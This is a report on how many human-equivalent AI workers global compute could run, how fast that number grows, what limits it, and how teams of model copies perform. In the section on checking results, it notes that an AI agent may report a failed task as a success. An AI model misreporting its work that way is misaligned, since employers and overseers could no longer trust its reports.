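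A model that generates tokens six times as fast as a person thinks can still take longer to do the same job, because it may use many more tokens. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, while GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million on a software task that takes a person an hour. If GPT-5 wrote all of those tokens at 54 a second, the task would take it between half an hour and five hours. At 750 tokens a second, it would take between 2 and 22 minutes. Newer models may need fewer tokens, which would shorten all of these times even at the same serving speed.

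On translation, however, the ratio of speeds understates GPT-5's lead, because GPT-5 needs so few tokens. The human figure is also rough, because it is based on counting thought as a stream of words, and chess players and engineers do much of their thinking without words. A model also does a good deal of calculation inside each pass that never appears as text.

Tokens from different models also aren't equally useful. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark generates tokens faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is a smaller model, and its speed doesn't help with problems it can't solve.

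Published speeds often leave out waiting time too. *About InferenceX*, SemiAnalysis' description of its benchmark, separates the speed at which text arrives once an answer has begun from the speed over the whole request. According to Vercel's figures, GPT-6 Astra took 3.4 seconds to begin and then wrote 47 tokens a second. At that rate, a 100-token reply would take 5.5 seconds, or 18 tokens a second overall. For an agent that makes hundreds of short requests, the wait before each reply can matter more than the writing speed. Running programs or waiting for a person adds more time.

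A better measure of an instance's speed is how long it takes to finish a task to a set standard, compared with how long a skilled person takes. The instance's time depends on the hardware, the number of tokens the model needs, how often it fails and how long its tools take. Training a model to solve a problem in half as many tokens roughly halves the time spent generating text on the same chips and frees the rack for other work.

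## How many human-equivalent AI workers could the available compute run?

In 2025, OpenAI's hardware could probably have done as much work each day as several million people, counting only tasks its models could do. The chips that memory makers can supply by the end of 2027 might do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, mainly because nobody knows how much computation an AI needs to do a day of human work.

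The estimates use different definitions of a worker. To make them comparable, this section counts eight hours of human work per calendar day as one worker. An instance that works at human pace around the clock therefore counts as three workers.

### Dividing by the computation of a brain

One method counts the computing power of a human brain as one worker. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He added that this software might be very hard to write.

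Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 480,000 of them at full speed would do about 8 × 10²⁵ a day. Chips running language models usually reach only a fraction of that speed. Assuming 5% to 30%, Epoch's researchers arrived at about 10²⁵ FLOP of useful work a day. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets through 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day:

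**10²⁵ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 116,000 brains**

They round this to 100,000. These brains never rest, so in eight-hour days they amount to about 350,000 workers.

Carlsmith's central figure is very uncertain. The estimates he drew from neuroscience ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which would give 35 million workers at the lowest estimate and 3,500 at the highest.

A bigger problem is that existing models don't work like brains. GPT-5 uses about 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At the speed of human thought, about 8.4 tokens a second, that comes to between 1 and 5 trillion FLOP/s, or 200 to 1,200 times less than the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s estimated for a brain. GPT-5 may be far more efficient than a brain, but it seems more likely that a brain does much more in the time it takes to think one word. It also has to see, move and keep a body running, most of which isn't needed for programming.

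The brain method makes most sense for a future system that can do everything a person can and is only as efficient as a brain. According to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026. If all of them ran models at the same fraction of their peak speed, this method would give about 14 million workers. The chip count is an estimate, because sellers often don't disclose exact sales. An earlier count relied on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

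### Counting tokens of thought

Another option is to compare the number of tokens a company's models produce in a day with the number a person processes. In one of two estimates of OpenAI's output, Epoch AI calculated that 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for about 17 to 100 trillion tokens, at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would handle about 4 billion a day by September, or 16 trillion tokens at an assumed 4,000 tokens per message. Developers who pay for direct access to the models might add another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

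A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day:

**19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers**

The calculation treats one GPT-5 token as worth one token of human thought. Epoch AI doubts that they are equal, because the ratio varies so much between tasks. It also mixes what OpenAI's chips could produce with what its customers were using. The median is close to the usage estimate and near the bottom of the range for the chips. If low demand was limiting output, the same chips could have run up to five times as many workers.

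Token counts can also include text that a model only reads. Epoch's researchers checked their 19 trillion against Google's total, reportedly 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. But Google counts tokens processed, which may include a lot of input. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, more than 85% of agents' tokens came from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Counting those cached tokens as thought would inflate the number of workers nearly sevenfold.

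### Counting the tokens a day's work takes

It is safer to ask how many tokens a model needs to finish work that people do. For this, Epoch AI used software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and has timed skilled people on the same tasks. At GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour-long task, eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million:

**19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers**

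**19 trillion ÷ 800,000 ≈ 24 million workers**

GPT-5 therefore needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the thinking-speed method allows. The calculation also treats a day's work as eight separate one-hour tasks, but longer tasks can take many more tokens per hour. Toby Ord's figure for two-hour tasks is $120 per hour of human work, which would buy 12 million output tokens at $10 per million. An eight-hour day would then take 96 million tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion would support only about 200,000 workers.

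Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers combines the two token methods, but the thinking-speed method's estimate of 80 million seems hardly to have raised it. The median is slightly below 7.6 million, the middle of the software range on a logarithmic scale, whereas an even blend of the two methods would give about 25 million. The 7 million is best read as an estimate for software work, with a wide interval to allow for other kinds of work.

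The article also describes this estimate as about 500 times the brain-based one, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. In an abstract of the same article, Epoch AI writes of "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier estimate of about 50 million. When both figures use an eight-hour day, the brain method gives 350,000 workers and the ratio falls to about 20.

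Seven million AI workers would be more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer. But the world's working population is over a hundred times larger, so even if each AI worker could fully replace a person, they wouldn't transform the whole economy. They could matter much more in a small field such as AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have roughly 10,000 staff combined, and not all of them are researchers.

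### The same calculation on newer chips

OpenAI's 2025 hardware is now a small part of the world's AI hardware. In its May 2026 study of token supply, Epoch AI assumed that all the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips were running Kimi K2.6, the open model from the rack example above. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, and they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

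With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts. That is about 1,700 trillion tokens a day, or 90 times the estimate for OpenAI. If Kimi K2.6 needed as many tokens as GPT-5 for a day of software work, the chips could run between 220 million and 2.2 billion workers.

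Longer prompts greatly reduce the number of workers. With 128,000-token prompts, potential output falls fortyfold, leaving 5 to 54 million. Coding agents that reuse their caches probably fall between the shorter-prompt and longer-prompt cases. Kimi K2.6 may also need more tokens than GPT-5, or fail at some tasks GPT-5 can do.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a much smaller figure of 6.8 million digital employees for the whole world, about as many as the estimate for OpenAI alone. But this figure counts AI employees, and the post estimates the output of each one separately. For code and documents, it assumes that each does as much as 10 to 100 people, so their total output would match that of 68 to 680 million people.

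### Counting how many agents the chips can hold

Researchers can also count running agents directly, without first estimating tokens. In October 2026, Jason Li at Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using leading models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises his method.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor, limits how many chips companies can make. Li calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips the projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. He counted an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

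Models that need less compute would allow many more agents. Li's central hardware assumption, combined with test results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, gives about 1.9 billion agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

Some of this can be checked against a public benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* page describes a test that replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve while meeting set performance targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives a result of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip. If Li used a similar number, his 1.9 billion agents imply about 33 million chips:

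**1.9 billion ÷ 57.5 ≈ 33 million**

On that many chips, 33 to 171 million agents would be only one to five per chip. The two totals therefore differ mostly because the models need different amounts of hardware. At 57.5 agents per chip, the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025 could already run nearly 200 million DeepSeek agents, or somewhat fewer if the GB200s are slower at this work.

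The number of agents per chip depends on the test conditions. In the same benchmark, the H200, an older Nvidia chip, ran only 1.4 agents, so the GB300 ran about 41 times as many. Epoch's own index of inference performance puts the GB300 only 8 times ahead, according to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch calculates the index for agents with 262,000 tokens of cached context, each processing about 1,000 new tokens per request. When its researchers checked the index against the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 achieved only about half the calculated throughput. A projection to the end of 2027 also depends on a guess about which models people will be running by then.

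Li and Bye convert agents to workers by comparing the hours they work. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 33 to 171 million agents would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. In this report, a person is assumed to work eight hours every day, including weekends, so the same agents amount to 100 to 510 million workers.

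However, an hour of an agent's time may produce much more or less than an hour of human work. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes about 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours. If it needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day of human work, it finishes between half a day's and five days' work in those 24 hours. The projected agents would then amount to 18 million to 920 million workers. Time spent waiting for programs to run would lower both figures.

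These totals assume that every chip runs agents all the time, although companies also need chips for training and research. Li and Bye consider a case where only 20% of the compute serves paying customers, which would leave 7 to 34 million agents. At current prices, customers would have to pay $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year for those agents. The leading developers' annualised revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will have to fall or many of the chips will sit unused.

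### Reusing the hardware that trained the model

A company that has finished training a model already owns enough chips to run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on this in 2024 when he predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that by about 2027, the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

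Such numbers come from a rough calculation. Training a model of any size takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, so in the time training takes, the same cluster could run the model on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

Suppose a cluster trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. The cluster could then produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 450 billion a day. If each worker used 240,000 tokens a day, that would support 1.9 million workers. If each used tokens at GPT-5's rate on software tasks, it would support between 56,000 and 560,000.

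This calculation tends to overstate the number of workers because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training a model. But it covers only one training cluster, and a large company has other chips. Several companies, each with its own hardware, may also have models of similar ability.

Amodei's prediction gives much larger numbers because he assumed higher speeds. A million instances at 10 to 100 times human speed would equal 30 to 300 million workers. He based those speeds on how fast models read and write, with a page taking perhaps 20 seconds to write. At 500 words a page, that is about 33 tokens a second, only four times the speed of human thought. It is far faster than a person types, but typing speed limits most people for only a small part of their working day.

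The *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, projects that the leading company will use 6% of its computing power at the end of 2027 to run a million copies of its AI researcher. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. Together they would produce about 58 trillion tokens a day, three times OpenAI's estimated total output in 2025. Measured by thinking speed, they would equal 240 million human workers. If they needed as many tokens as GPT-5 does for a day of software work, they would equal 7 to 72 million.

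Neither conversion is exact, because these copies are supposed to be much better at research than GPT-5. The serving speed is plausible, since 500 words a second is about 670 tokens a second, and OpenAI already advertises up to 750 on Cerebras machines. The amount of hardware is less certain, because the world's stock would have to grow fivefold in about nineteen months from May 2026 to reach the forecast's 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

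### The estimates in one unit

The table gives each estimate in millions of workers. All rows except brain computation, thinking speed and the combined estimate rely on the assumption that a day of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, as it did for GPT-5 on software tasks. The row for concurrent agents also uses an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second for each agent.

| Estimate | Hardware | Workers (millions) |
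|---|---|---|
| Brain computation | OpenAI, 2025 | 0.35 (0.0035 to 35) |
| Human thinking speed | OpenAI, 2025 | 80 |
| Software tasks | OpenAI, 2025 | 2.4 to 24 |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | OpenAI, 2025 | 7 (0.4 to 300) |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000-token prompts | All GB200 and GB300 chips, end of 2025 | 5 to 54 |
| Kimi K2.6, 8,000-token prompts | All GB200 and GB300 chips, end of 2025 | 220 to 2,200 |
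| Reused training cluster | One cluster, 15 trillion training tokens in 100 days | 0.06 to 0.6 |
| AI 2027's million copies | 6% of one company's compute, end of 2027 | 7 to 72 |
| Concurrent agents, leading models | Chips made with memory shipped 2025–2027 | 18 to 920 |

The rows cover very different amounts of hardware, which explains many of the gaps between them. But the first four rows describe the same chips and still range from a few thousand workers to 300 million. Of these, the software estimate deserves the most weight, because it counts the tokens a model used on work that people also do. It would be much more useful if researchers repeated it with newer models and other kinds of work.

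### Whether the workers are equivalent

Far fewer agents seem to be running than the hardware could support. Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents running at a time in September 2026, less than a thousandth of the 33 million at the low end of Li's projection. By the conversion in the table, 30,000 agents would do the work of 16,000 to 160,000 people. But Anthropic is only one company, and the projection covers chips that nobody had made yet.

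Those agents may not be able to replace that many employees. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own work in November 2026, none met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI's standards may be higher than those of most offices, and its tasks may be unusually hard to delegate. But if a model keeps producing work that an employer wouldn't accept, the number of equivalent workers for that kind of work is zero, though the model's output can still save employees time.

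How many people's work one AI instance can do also varies among the tasks that models can do. A post on 01.me compares writing code with operating ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7% of tasks and people completed 72.4%. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps per task as people, and each step took longer as the task went on. The post concludes that an AI employee is no faster than a person at this work, and may be slower. If the post is also right that an AI employee can write as much code as 10 to 100 people, the same chips could do the work of at least ten times as many programmers as office clerks.

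Suppose AI could do half the hours of work in every job at a large group of companies. Seven million AI workers could then take over half the work of 14 million people, but they couldn't fully replace any of them. The companies might need fewer employees if they could regroup the remaining work into new jobs. That would take time, and some of the remaining work would be hard to separate from what the AI had taken over.

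People would also have to check the results. In October 2026, when asked whether AI can automate AI research, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An employer can't rely on an agent's own report if that report may describe a failed task as a success. If a person spends ten minutes checking each hour-long task, an AI worker doing eight such tasks a day takes up a sixth of that person's eight-hour shift. Seven million AI workers would need about 1.2 million people to check their work, more than a hundred times the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

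## How fast is the number of possible AI workers growing, and what limits it?

The number of AI workers of a given ability that the world's chips could run is growing roughly eight- to tenfold a year. More and better chips about triple the number each year, and better algorithms about triple it again. This growth may slow, because AI companies already buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that the world produces. Whenever developers reach a new level of ability, the number of workers that chips could run at that level also starts much lower.

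### Counting each gain once

There are two ways to combine the trends:

**growth in workers = growth in computing power × fall in computation per worker**

**growth in workers = growth in spending × fall in cost per worker**

Better chips raise computing power in the first formula and lower the cost per worker in the second. Each formula counts them once.

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and its May 2026 study of token supply uses 3.4. Algorithmic progress divides the computation needed per worker by about three each year. By the first formula, the number of possible workers therefore grows about tenfold a year (3.4 × 3).

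Josh You estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing about 70% a year. A dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more computing power each year, so with threefold annual algorithmic progress, the cost per AI worker falls about 4.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.7-fold growth in spending gives about 7.6-fold annual growth in the number of possible AI workers.

The second answer is lower mainly because spending determines how many chips companies add, while the first calculation uses the total stock. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That matches the spending figures, since 1.7 × 1.49 is also about 2.5. After a surge like the one in 2023, the stock keeps growing faster than the additions for a while:

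| Year | Computing power added | Total stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7× |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7× |

These quantities are made up, but the real stock seems to be following a similar path. Measured in 8-bit computing power, it grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. Using 2.6 in the first formula gives about 7.8-fold growth in workers, almost the same as the spending calculation. Eightfold is therefore a better estimate of the current yearly rate, and tenfold is a better estimate of the average since 2022. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, the current rate drops to about fivefold.

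Multiplying the 3.4-fold growth in computing power by the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a test score would overstate growth in the number of possible AI workers. The fall in price partly reflects thinner profit margins and cheaper chips, and cheaper chips also helped the stock of computing power to grow. The result would be 44-fold growth a year, or nearly 2,000-fold over two years, compared with 60- to 100-fold from the calculations above.

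*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) estimates growth of about 25-fold a year by multiplying 2.5-fold growth in inference computing power by a tenfold gain in efficiency. Its figure for computing power is lower than Epoch AI's, so the whole difference comes from efficiency. A tenfold gain is close to the yearly fall in prices and well above most estimates of algorithmic progress alone. With a threefold gain, the same calculation would give 7.5-fold growth.

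### Why capacity for agents grew faster

The number of agents that AI chips can run depends on more than the chips' computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while computing power grew 2.6-fold. These figures compare all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026.

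The agent figure comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Agents with long contexts need large KV caches, so the index accounts for how much memory a chip has, how fast it can read that memory, how quickly it exchanges data with other chips and whether it can calculate at low precision.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips improved more on these features than on peak arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, by mid-2026 they supplied about 73% of the world's agent capacity but only 50% of its peak computing power. This means they could serve about 2.7 times as many agent requests per unit of peak computing power as the other chips.

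Suppose a company with 100 H200s, from Nvidia's previous generation, adds 50 GB300s. If each GB300 does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H200, the company's computing power rises from 100 units to 225. But each GB300 counts as eight H200s in the index for agents, so agent capacity rises from 100 units to 500.

Epoch AI also estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, meaning the speed at which they can read their memory, has grown about 4.1-fold a year. The estimate ranges from 4.0 to 4.5 depending on which versions of each chip companies are assumed to have bought. In its May study, Epoch AI expected inference capacity to grow more slowly, at 3.4-fold a year, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck if memory bandwidth keeps growing faster than arithmetic capacity.

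Agent capacity will probably grow less than 4.6-fold a year from here. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and growth in total capacity should slow towards that rate. Epoch AI also expects each chip in Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, to have only about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300.

Multiplying 4.6 by threefold algorithmic progress would give about 14-fold growth in workers, but this could again count some gains twice, because the index includes chips' gains from low-precision arithmetic and the estimate of algorithmic progress includes savings from storing models at low precision. The index also measures what the hardware could do with good software, and operators may take a long time to reach that performance.

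### Memory, packaging, power and money

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor manufacturing. Chip designers could take more processor capacity from makers of phones and computers, but buying everyone else's share of memory and packaging would add only about a tenth to their supply.

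Making more AI chips requires more memory and packaging. The memory maker Micron valued the market for high-bandwidth memory at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Both grew slightly less than twofold, while installed computing power grew 2.7-fold. Better chip designs presumably explain most of the difference, although the memory figures are in dollars, so they also reflect price changes.

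Electricity supply has had to grow almost as fast as computing capacity. The power supply of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The company's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in that time, so capacity per watt less than doubled. If the power supply kept tripling every year, it would reach about 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027. All the world's AI chips together needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder.

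Newer chips make power less of a constraint on agents than on computing in general. NVIDIA claims that a GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the company's older H200. This is its best result with one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Expansion is also getting harder to pay for. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep expanding. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds it feasible for current trends to continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

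### How much of the supply goes to frontier AI

Companies use many of their chips to train models and run experiments. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers, after giving research the larger share in 2024. If the split stays constant, it reduces how many AI workers a company can run but not how fast that number grows. With an even split, moving every research chip to inference would double the number once, the same increase that eightfold annual growth produces in about four months.

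The division is also becoming less clear because companies use AI agents in their own research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth can't continue for long without taking computing power from other uses.

Frontier developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI added up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 38% of the estimated 16 million in operation. The rest included chips running recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and open models.

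OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. You estimates that the world total tripled in 2025, and calculates that at those rates, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total, they would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% in five. As long as their computing power grew fourfold a year, and with threefold algorithmic progress a year, each company could run about 12 times as many workers every year. Much of that growth would come from taking over chips that already existed or that other companies would have bought, so the 12-fold rate shouldn't be used to project the world total.

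Once the largest developers have most of the world's chips, their computing power can't keep growing faster than the world supply. You's projection starts from total AI capital spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually for the amount of computing power added to quadruple every year, reaching roughly $7 trillion in 2029. In You's view, spending could grow that fast only if AI dramatically accelerated the whole economy.

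### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that demand for tokens was probably growing much faster than supply. Google was processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, and Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated that the worldwide total had also risen about tenfold. The supply of tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year.

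The same study estimated that demand could reach between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The low end assumes about a million output tokens per engineer per day, based on Meta's reported usage. The high end assumes 25 million, the amount of Kimi K2.6 output that Apple's reported limit of $300 a day would buy.

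With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could supply about 20 billion output tokens a second, five times the high estimate of demand. If demand grew tenfold a year and supply grew 3.4-fold, the surplus would last about a year and a half. With 128,000-token prompts, the same chips could supply only 500 million output tokens a second, so heavy use of coding agents could already exceed supply. Other AI chips could add to both supply figures.

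The growth rates are hard to compare because a token from a small model counts the same as one from a large model. If users were moving to smaller models, the computation they needed grew less than tenfold. Some of the counts include input, so longer prompts can raise the total without giving users more output. Price cuts may also have encouraged extra use.

For users who don't need the newest models, better algorithms could close most of the gap between growth in hardware and growth in demand. Multiplying the 3.4-fold growth in hardware by threefold algorithmic progress gives about tenfold, which matches the growth in demand. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits Epoch AI's expectation that everyday users will move to smaller models while large models get more expensive.

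By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, according to You. Anthropic had also cut some customers' usage limits at busy times. For a company that rents its chips, the price rise cancels part of the gain from better algorithms, so its cost per worker would fall about 2.3-fold in a year instead of threefold. Some American businesses were switching to weaker models, so the fall in the average price they paid per token between March and September doesn't rule out a shortage of the best models.

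### Why the count restarts

All these growth rates apply to a fixed level of ability. A new frontier model usually needs more computation for each task, so the same chips can run fewer copies of it.

Suppose the world's chips can run 10 million workers based on today's best model, and that this number grows tenfold in a year. They can then run 100 million workers of the same ability. But if a more capable model needs 20 times as much computation per worker as the old one does by then, the same chips can run only 5 million of the new workers, half the number of old-model workers they could run a year earlier.

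Jason Li's October 2026 projection has a similar gap. The same hardware can run 11 to 58 times as many agents with an efficient open model as with leading models, but the open model's agents may not be able to do the same work.

The number of workers at the frontier stays level if the computation per worker rises as fast as the total supply, and falls if it rises faster. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running record-setting models on three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Capital spending grew only 1.7-fold a year. If cost per worker followed even the low end of that range, the number of workers at the frontier would fall by more than 40% a year. That range is rough, though, and many customers use frontier models at cheaper settings.

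The number of copies that can run when an AI ability first appears matters as much as how fast that number grows. If the first system able to do a particular research job appeared when there were enough chips to run 100,000 copies, reaching 10 million would take about two years and three months at eightfold growth per year. If the system needed a hundredth of the computation, 10 million copies could run from the start.

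## Do many copies together achieve more than one copy can?

Many copies of a model can solve more problems than one copy can in a single attempt, and they can finish some very large jobs in days instead of months. On other work, a team of agents does worse than one agent using the same total amount of computing power. Research is the work that matters most for getting AI past human level, and nobody has measured how many copies could usefully work on a research problem at once.

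### Repeated attempts

In the simplest collective, the copies never communicate. Each one attempts the whole problem, and the group succeeds if any of them does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for n attempts:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each of 20 independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, with the second adding 9 percentage points and the twentieth adding 1.4.

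The formula assumes that a failed attempt reveals nothing about the next one. Copies of one model have the same weights and see the same problem, so they often fail together. An average success rate of 10% can arise in very different ways:

| Success rate on each problem | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 88% |
| 20% on half the problems, zero on the rest | 10% | 49% |
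| 100% on a tenth of the problems, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% |

Real models seem to fall between the extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open DeepSeek model attempt a set of real software faults up to 250 times each. A single attempt fixed 15.9% of the faults, and 250 attempts fixed 56%. The record for a single attempt by any system was then 43%, so many copies of a weaker model did better than one copy of a stronger one. But if every fault had been equally hard, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them. The model evidently had almost no chance of fixing many of the faults, and running more copies helped little with those.

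The 56% also counts a fault as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the tests. Without tests, someone has to choose one of the attempts, and choosing at random gives the same success rate as making a single attempt.

Voting among copies is a partial substitute for a test. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of 21 answers is right about 83% of the time and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 21 is right 17% of the time, and more votes lower that further. On questions with many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered, but it loses if the copies share a misconception.

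In an early test of voting, Wang and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions for each problem in a set of school mathematics problems and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. But Brown and colleagues found that the gains from voting levelled off after several hundred samples, even though the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising. The new correct answers were too rare to win a vote.

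### Teams with a fixed budget

Agents can also divide a problem among themselves and check each other's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent team, the agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralized team, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the decentralized team, the agents debated one another. The hybrid team had both a lead agent and direct messages between members.

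The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. They kept the instructions and tools the same, and gave each team the same total budget as a single agent. The table shows average success rates across the models. Some figures for the worst teams are calculated from the percentage changes the researchers report.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
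|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralized) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

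The best team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, and the worst team did 70% worse on planning. The average change across all tasks and team types was −0.3%. The small differences in the software and command-line results mean little, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

The financial questions were easy to split among several agents. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent with the same budget had to go through these sources one at a time and covered less of each.

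The planning tasks had no work that a team could usefully divide. To craft a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents contributed nothing, and the team spent part of its budget on messages about their work.

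Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold for centralized ones. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that failed coordination causes, not of how often teams fail. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose by a factor of about 1.3 at most.

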